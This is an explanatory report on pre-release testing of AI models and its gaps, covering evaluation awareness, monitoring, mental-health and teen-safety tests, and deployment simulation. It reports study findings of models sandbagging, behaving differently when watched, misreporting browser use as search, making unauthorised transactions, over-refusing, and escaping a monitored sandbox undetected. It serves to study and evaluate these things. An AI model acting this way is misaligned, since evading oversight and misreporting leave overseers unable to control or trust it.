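Developers often assess an update by comparing it with the model before it. If each new version closely resembles the last, developers can justify light testing each time. But small differences accumulate, and the newest version may be very different from the last one that anyone tested thoroughly. Suppose a test has a margin of error of 4 points and every update raises the score by 3. Each increase is within the margin of error, but five updates raise the score by 15 points.

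Anthropic's recent models form a chain of this kind. METR's summaries on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 appeared within five months, on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026. METR considered Mythos 5 roughly in line with the existing trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research as in line with current trends too. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards for general use, and Anthropic released it with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. METR then judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

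Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI, an outside tester, did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out. The gap was limited, because Anthropic and METR both tested 5.1 and UK AISI tested a pre-release version of 5.2. Still, if UK AISI had found a new fault in 5.2, it would have had no pre-release results of its own to check whether 5.1 already had the fault.

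AI models' measured ability in biology has grown steadily. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which scientists worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks it unlikely that this one increment made the decisive difference, but he sums up the trend as "The frog continues to boil" and doubts that the method would reveal a step change in advance. He also wants Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed the threshold. A fixed threshold can guard against gradual change, but it works poorly if the developer decides what counts as crossing it only after seeing the scores.

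There is still a reasonable case for testing small updates lightly. Testers have limited time, and three weeks spent on a minor revision may leave three weeks less for a flagship model. Many updates change little that matters for safety. Developers with enough computing power can also rerun automated test suites within hours. With 200 attempts running at once, the 800-hour suite in the illustration would take four hours. SecureBio caught the lost refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra within days using its ready-made test.

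Charnock and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would allow black-box access for a minor update, but even then they set a minimum of 20 business days.

Rerunning automated tests seems good enough to catch known kinds of fault quickly. It is less effective when a model changes gradually over successive updates, because tests written for an older model may not cover abilities that only the newer one has. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing each update with both its immediate predecessor and the last thoroughly tested version, and by commissioning a full evaluation once the accumulated difference passes a set threshold.

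### What more time would not fix

Some problems would remain even if every tester had months. A model may recognise that it is being tested, it may deliberately perform badly, and even an accurate result may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness has become very common in some tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by UK AISI on 2 December 2026, examines how easily monitors can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. It concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain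 of thought.

The 96% measures how often the thought occurred, not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring the second by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) recounts that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit scored high enough to count, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other test results for the awareness.

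A small experiment by peralice suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could make cheating look much rarer than it is.

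A model that thinks nobody real is involved might also behave worse in a test than it would in ordinary use. In UK AISI's hacking test, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. But Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

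Repeating the same test doesn't solve this, as with Apollo's work on Astra. New scenarios can help, but each new model may recognize scenarios as tests that the last one did not.

Careful reading of transcripts may also become less useful, because models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. UK AISI also tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts carried out by Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2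 refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would defeat a capability test more directly. If a model hides an ability, extra attempts may only produce more low scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and more widespread evaluation awareness, than the company believes. The evidence that frontier models sandbag without instruction seems weaker than the evidence for evaluation awareness. Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model further on the task or by examining its internal workings, and for this the kind of access they have matters more than the number of days. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box access has proved the most useful for finding hidden ability in open models, but that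 outside testers had not yet tried it on closed ones.

Testers commonly examine a model by itself, in an artificial setting and over a limited number of steps, but after release companies connect it to their own data and tools and give it their own instructions. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that use models built elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues note that the scaffolding around a model can greatly change what it can do. A test of the model alone may therefore not predict how a bank's assistant will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak connection between pre-release results and a model's usefulness or risk in practice.

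Developers can make tests more like real use by drawing on real past conversations, and outside testers could do more if they knew which tools and instructions the public version would have. But people find new uses for a model after its release, and pre-release tests won't cover all of them.

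## How are effects on people tested before release?

In most tests of a model's effects on people, the tester gives the model a conversation, the model writes a reply, and a second language model grades that reply against a written policy or a list of criteria. Clinicians often help write the criteria but rarely do the grading, because testing one model can produce many thousands of replies. The tests differ mainly in where the conversations come from and what the score counts.

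### Difficult prompts

OpenAI's main test set, Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations based on real use. The company introduced it after its models came close to full marks on an older set. The score is the share of replies that OpenAI's policies allow. OpenAI runs the test without classifiers or other safeguards outside the model, so the score measures only the model's own behavior.

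The table gives results from OpenAI's card for an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6. It compares the updated GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT, on this test and two others explained below. A score of 1 would mean that every reply passed.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Difficult prompts | Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 |
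| Difficult prompts | Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Difficult prompts | Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Users under 18 | Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Users under 18 | Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Users under 18 | Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Users under 18 | Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Simulated users | Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Simulated users | Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
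| Simulated users | Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

On the difficult prompts, OpenAI considers only the declines on gore and sexual content statistically significant. It added a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content and released the model. Some of the prompt sets seem small. Across six models, every hate score is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, as zero, one or two failures on 57 prompts would give.

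OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test of this kind. But the way OpenAI chooses the prompts tends to favour newer models. If test builders pick conversations that the old model got wrong, the old model will score low, and a new model that is no safer overall but makes different mistakes will score higher.

OpenAI runs its riskier test conversations about self-harm and violence with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on all of these test sets.

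A model could pass all these tests by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so OpenAI also measures unnecessary refusals. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. The evidence for the smaller GPT-6 Luna is less clear. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores for resisting jailbreaks may come from a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

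The tests for users under 18 work the same way. Under OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, for example, the model should not take part in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI first published these scores in August 2026. Astra's largest gains over GPT-5.6 Sol were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between the models, even though the eating-disorder score rose by 17 points, which again suggests a small set of prompts. OpenAI ran Astra's test with its under-18 protections switched on, so the scores apply only to teenagers the company has identified as under 18.

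OpenAI opened the Astra card with seven highlights, including one on high-risk conversations and users under 18. None of the seven highlights that Mowshowitz lists from the GPT-6.2 card concerns users' wellbeing. They deal with hacking, AI self-improvement, alignment, jailbreaks, evaluation awareness, monitoring and the copying of models. The GPT-6.2 card does have a chapter on model safety and behaviour, so the highlights don't imply that OpenAI skipped wellbeing tests.

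### How OpenAI came to test for emotional reliance

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance or for signs of psychosis and mania. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It published the first test scores for these problems in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, 81 days after GPT-5's public release.

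The addendum introduced two sets of difficult prompts. The emotional-reliance set checks whether the model writes anything that OpenAI's policies forbid about unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental-health set does the same for conversations in which a user may be having delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI then ran both sets on the version of GPT-5 from 15 August, which ChatGPT users had been talking to, and on the October update:

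| Set | 15 August version | 3 October version | Fall in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

The August version failed nearly three-quarters of the mental-health prompts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, but nobody had a score of this kind when the model launched.

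OpenAI's best-known figure from the update is a 65–80% cut in responses that "fall short of our desired behavior." This is a relative reduction, so if 10 answers in 1,000 fell short before the update, between 2 and 3.5 would fall short after it. The addendum gives no starting rate, so readers can't work out how many such answers remained.

The range also doesn't match any of the four decreases in the table above, so OpenAI seems to have measured it differently. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* says the improvements covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. Its headline is a little too strong, because an answer can fall short of what OpenAI wants without being unsafe. OpenAI counted answers, so the percentage doesn't show whether fewer people came to harm.

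### Simulated users

A fixed prompt tests one reply, but many of the worst cases develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's older tests for these cases used conversations whose earlier part was written in advance. Its card for GPT-5.1 describes very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, used to test whether the new model continues in the same way. The new model writes only the last reply, so it cannot affect the earlier part of the conversation.

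In the newer test, another model plays the user and reacts to each reply. The score is the share of all replies from the tested model that follow OpenAI's policies. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

Because the score counts replies, it doesn't show how many conversations went wrong. Suppose a tester runs ten conversations with 20 replies each. The score is 0.90 if every conversation contains two bad replies, but it is also 0.90 if nine conversations have none and all 20 replies in the tenth, with a suicidal user, are bad.

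OpenAI released the August update of GPT-5.6 even though it scored worse on self-harm in tests with simulated users. The score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a drop OpenAI considers statistically significant. OpenAI had also tried the model on live users and saw no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to look into why the two results differed.

OpenAI may have been right to trust the live trial, since the simulated users are designed to be difficult. But people in crisis make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so a trial would have to be large to detect a change among them. The card doesn't give the trial's size.

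OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a newer test that covers less extreme situations, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and attempts to support somebody else. OpenAI built it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts because most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. The benchmark came out on 23 September, 20 days after Astra, and has its own section in the card OpenAI published in October for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

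### How far to trust the graders

All of these scores depend on the grading model. *CounselBench* (2025) compared such graders with 100 mental health professionals, who rated answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and online human therapists. The grading models consistently rated the AI answers too highly and missed safety problems that the professionals noticed. Graders have probably improved since, as those models are now old. If a grader inflates every model's scores equally, comparisons between models can still be sound.

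Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues more recently found closer agreement in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Experts reviewed a sample of automated grades, and their majority view matched the grade in 83.3% of cases. That is good enough to find large differences between models, but less reassuring for scores close to 1. If OpenAI's graders were wrong in one case out of six, their errors would far outnumber the failures implied by a score of 0.98.

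A grader may also favour models from its own developer. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health conversations selected from OpenAI's HealthBench and reviewed by clinicians, therefore used graders from more than one company.

### HealthBench, from one question to a score

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well a model answers health questions. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own criteria written by a physician. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians practising in 60 countries took part.

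The item below is invented, but it shows how the scoring works. A parent writes that a three-year-old has had a fever of 39°C since the morning and asks what to give. The physician's list has four criteria:

- **+5 points:** the answer lists warning signs that call for urgent care.
- **+3 points:** it explains that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight.
- **+2 points:** it recommends plenty of fluids.
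- **−6 points:** it suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

The model's answer lists the warning signs and recommends fluids but omits how to work out the dose. The grading model checks each criterion and awards 5 + 2 = 7 of 10 possible points, or 70%. If the answer had also suggested aspirin, it would have received 1 point, or 10%.

The benchmark score is the average over all the conversations. Astra's average was 56.9 on a scale of 100. OpenAI then applies its correction for length, which on HealthBench takes off 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same for every 500 below. Astra's answers had 1,760 characters on average, so they earned a small bonus:

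56.9 + 2.99 × (2,000 − 1,760) / 500 = 58.3

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 on the same test. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult selection, Astra scored 36.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 33.1.

Correcting for length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Professional, the version with clinicians' questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5 before the correction and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1. GPT-6 Sol's answers were only about half as long, and after the correction it led by 60.8 to 60.5. Which model is better for a doctor therefore depends on how much the doctor values short answers. On the ordinary HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol fell by 3.8 points even with the correction. OpenAI says this is because the model's answers were shorter than the range used to calibrate the penalties, so they covered fewer of the details on the physicians' lists.

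OpenAI now thinks HealthBench, which is more than a year old, is close to the point where differences between frontier models' scores are mostly noise. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, another version of HealthBench.

### Wrong facts and unwanted actions

People can also be harmed by relying on a false statement. OpenAI tests for this by taking real conversations in which users reported a factual error and checking whether the new model repeats that error or makes others. The August card also covers a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the replies for mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these questions than GPT-5.5 Instant.

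Models that act as agents can spend a user's money or send private data to the wrong person. OpenAI tests for this in realistic copies of workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though every task can be completed safely. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. In normal use, OpenAI also gives the model a policy on when to ask for approval, and with that policy the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. Astra's advantage is therefore much smaller under the conditions users experience.

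### Flattery and bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Testers can measure it by having a simulated user state a false belief and checking whether the model agrees. To test for bias, they can send the same question several times, changing only the asker's name, sex or ethnicity, and compare the answers.

OpenAI's recent cards give little space to flattery and bias. In the original GPT-5 card, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. The August 2026 card has no section on either subject, and neither do the Astra card's chapters on model safety, health and alignment, as OpenAI's table of contents shows. Some of the other tests overlap with these subjects; for example, a model that encourages a user's delusions fails the mental-health test. But the hate test measures whether a model writes hateful text, so a model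 could pass it while giving women worse career advice than men.

### Comparing developers

Developers' own scores don't allow good comparisons between companies, because each company chooses its own test conversations, policies and graders. OpenAI warns that even its own scores are generally not comparable across different system cards. A fair comparison needs one tester to run the same test on every model.

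Transluce, a research group that studies how AI models behave, published the broadest comparison of this kind on 31 August 2026. The group tested 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok), Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It created 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations of roughly 20 messages each. It then used automated judges to look for 14 behaviours it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts, and used human labelling as one check on the judges.

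The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with roughly 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or assisting suicide. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with stories about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few helped draft farewell notes.

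The range of 2–36% is wide enough to matter when someone chooses a chatbot. Some developers could probably reduce these failures a good deal, since others already have.

Transluce worked with some of the companies it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which made the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their public chatbots with the versions software developers use. The public chatbots showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer. Transluce lists no such arrangement with Meta or SpaceXAI. It has published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the three companies, which lets others judge how independent the work was.

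All of these models were already on the market when Transluce published its results. The newest dated from July 2026, so the comparison does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. But a developer could test an unreleased model with the same simulated users, which Transluce has made public.

To test for effects beyond mental health, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues combined 809 measures from 26 existing benchmarks and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They were weakest at supporting people's own learning. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm but 15.9 points for being helpful, so a buyer who compares models only on helpfulness would miss most of the difference between them.

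### Deployment simulation

Difficult prompts and simulated users show how a model behaves under pressure. A developer also needs to know how often things will go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published on 16 June, sets out the five steps of the company's method for estimating this from past conversations:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
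2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not seen before.
4. A grading model checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the launch, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

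The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and checked their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against roughly 700,000 real replies from the second and third weeks after its launch.

Nine of the 20 categories concern forbidden content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper, gives these rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so 1.0 is a perfect forecast.

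| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
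| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Most of these forecasts were fairly close, and the median error factor across all models and categories was 1.5. But six of the nine were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model. An earlier forecast for self-harm was less accurate. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, and the observed rate was 5.0.

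The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT software, and they think they can fix these differences. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the real software perfectly.

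A model's failure rate on difficult test prompts can be far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts, but only 0.0037% of its replies in real use broke the self-harm rules, a rate about 350 times lower.

Developers can still use difficult prompts to predict whether a problem will become more or less common. The researchers compared this method with deployment simulation on the nine content categories over three releases, which gave 27 predictions. Deployment simulation got the direction right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most for a release decision, deployment simulation was right 12 times out of 13, while the difficult prompts were right 7 times out of 13, little better than chance.

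Simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate overall as the simulation, which was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts also don't quite match the paper's title, because only the first set was made before the model's release. The researchers registered that set on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts beat the difficult prompts by a margin that chance could explain (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did clearly better, but the researchers later corrected mistakes in their data and no longer treat that result as confirmed.

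Deployment simulation has an advantage over traditional tests because models are much less likely to recognise it as a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and nearly all of the traditional tests.

The sample leaves out many people because it includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone worried about privacy might well choose a temporary chat to discuss suicide.

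OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even if each sent only one message, a failure at that rate would happen more than 5,000 times a week.

The most important limit in testing for effects on people is that the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation a user had with an older model. The researchers tried longer simulations and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, which is a fair reason to keep the method simple for content such as hate or violence. But emotional reliance may build up because of how a person responds to a model over many conversations. If the new model is warmer than the old one, and people start talking to it every night instead of calling a friend, the old conversations won't show that. The nine content categories also don't include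 emotional reliance or mental health.

Outside testers could use a less accurate version of the method on models from several developers without seeing anyone's private data. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. The average error factor rose to 2.44, from 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data, and the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

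OpenAI used deployment simulation for Astra, with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. For self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, the card's safety and health chapters contain scores from difficult prompts and simulated users, but no forecast of how often Astra would fail people in ordinary use.

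## Which harms to people do those tests miss?

Developers test mostly for harm that a grader can see in a reply, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm. They focus much less on unfair treatment, loss of privacy and the gradual effects of talking to a chatbot every day.

### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers disclose about seven such topics. Between July and October 2025 they gathered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of the 248, and developers wrote the other 37, including 20 in which they tested their own models alongside competitors'.

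The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on every topic. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague assurance that the developer checks for a problem, 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers that evaluated one of the topics, so nearly every paper they found had something to score, while a developer's report got a 0 for each topic it left out. The developers' scores are low even without the comparison, as the averages for four large companies show:

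| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
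| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All topics | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Reporting has become less detailed over time, though not steadily. The average score across all topics fell from 1.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, when the bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09. Changes within one company are better evidence, because the mix of developers varies from quarter to quarter. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

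Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and cited the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others complained that they lacked staff and usable methods, and one called designing new evaluation frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that developers would skip some of these tests even with more time before launch.

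The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how good its tests were. The seven topics also exclude emotional dependence, delusions and other effects that depend on how people use a product.

Outside research on bias and unequal treatment may also have little influence on a release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and some of the outside evaluators receive money from the developers they help to evaluate.

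*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) came out well before most of these reports. It reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and identified three gaps. Few tests covered images, audio or video (the modality gap), several ethical and social risks had no test (the risk coverage gap), and most tests examined a model without the setting in which people use it (the context gap). All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one large developer knew about these gaps in 2024.

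### GPT-4o's launch in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later *The Washington Post* reported, citing employees, that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

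The single week of rushed tests covered dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. This is consistent with the two and a half months of outside red teaming that OpenAI's own documents imply, because the red teaming was different work.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to court records quoted by PolitiFact, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". The parents allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. Users and families made a similar claim in seven more suits filed in California that November. In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the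 company also faced a subpoena in a multistate investigation into possible harm to users.

A longer testing period might not have caught the problem, even if the allegation about testing time is true. OpenAI had no test for emotional reliance in May 2024 or when it released GPT-5 fifteen months later. Its testers had noticed warning signs. In GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI reported that some early users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and listed the subject for further study. Several extra weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to develop a test based on that observation. Haste may have made this less likely, but most of the delay in developing a test came after the launch.

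### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. The update had looked good in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the version labelled "HH" became the favourite in the A/B tests because people came back to it more often. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, tried HH in an informal "vibe check", found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers approved it anyway.

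Lack of time seems to have mattered little here, since the team found the fault before launch. But OpenAI had no sycophancy score to weigh against the favourable A/B results, and it later acknowledged that it should have given the team's warning more weight. The A/B measure also made the problem harder to see, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may bring people back more often, which could have raised the score.

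Some users suffered more serious harm than excessive praise. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month talking with ChatGPT, which encouraged his belief that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI had already withdrawn the update by then, so the rollback had not removed ChatGPT's tendency to encourage delusions.

### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. By mid-January X had restricted such edits. Later that month, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated Grok unsafe for teenagers. It cited weak guardrails and poor identification of users under 18, and noted that Grok and its developer, xAI, were under investigation over the images.

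People needed no elaborate jailbreak, so a tester could have found this fault in minutes by uploading a photograph and asking for the edit. More days of testing would therefore have made little difference unless xAI tried such requests and was willing to block them. The fault falls within the modality gap that Rauh and colleagues described in 2024.

The person in the photograph is not part of the conversation. The exchange can look like a success to the user, who asked for an image and got it. A test can catch the harm only if its designers have thought of people outside the conversation and written a rule to protect them.

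### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features, not a separate model. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

The most detailed outside test of these protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which came out on 7 October. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August and ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. It takes money from industry, including companies whose products it rates, but says it keeps full editorial independence.

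Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

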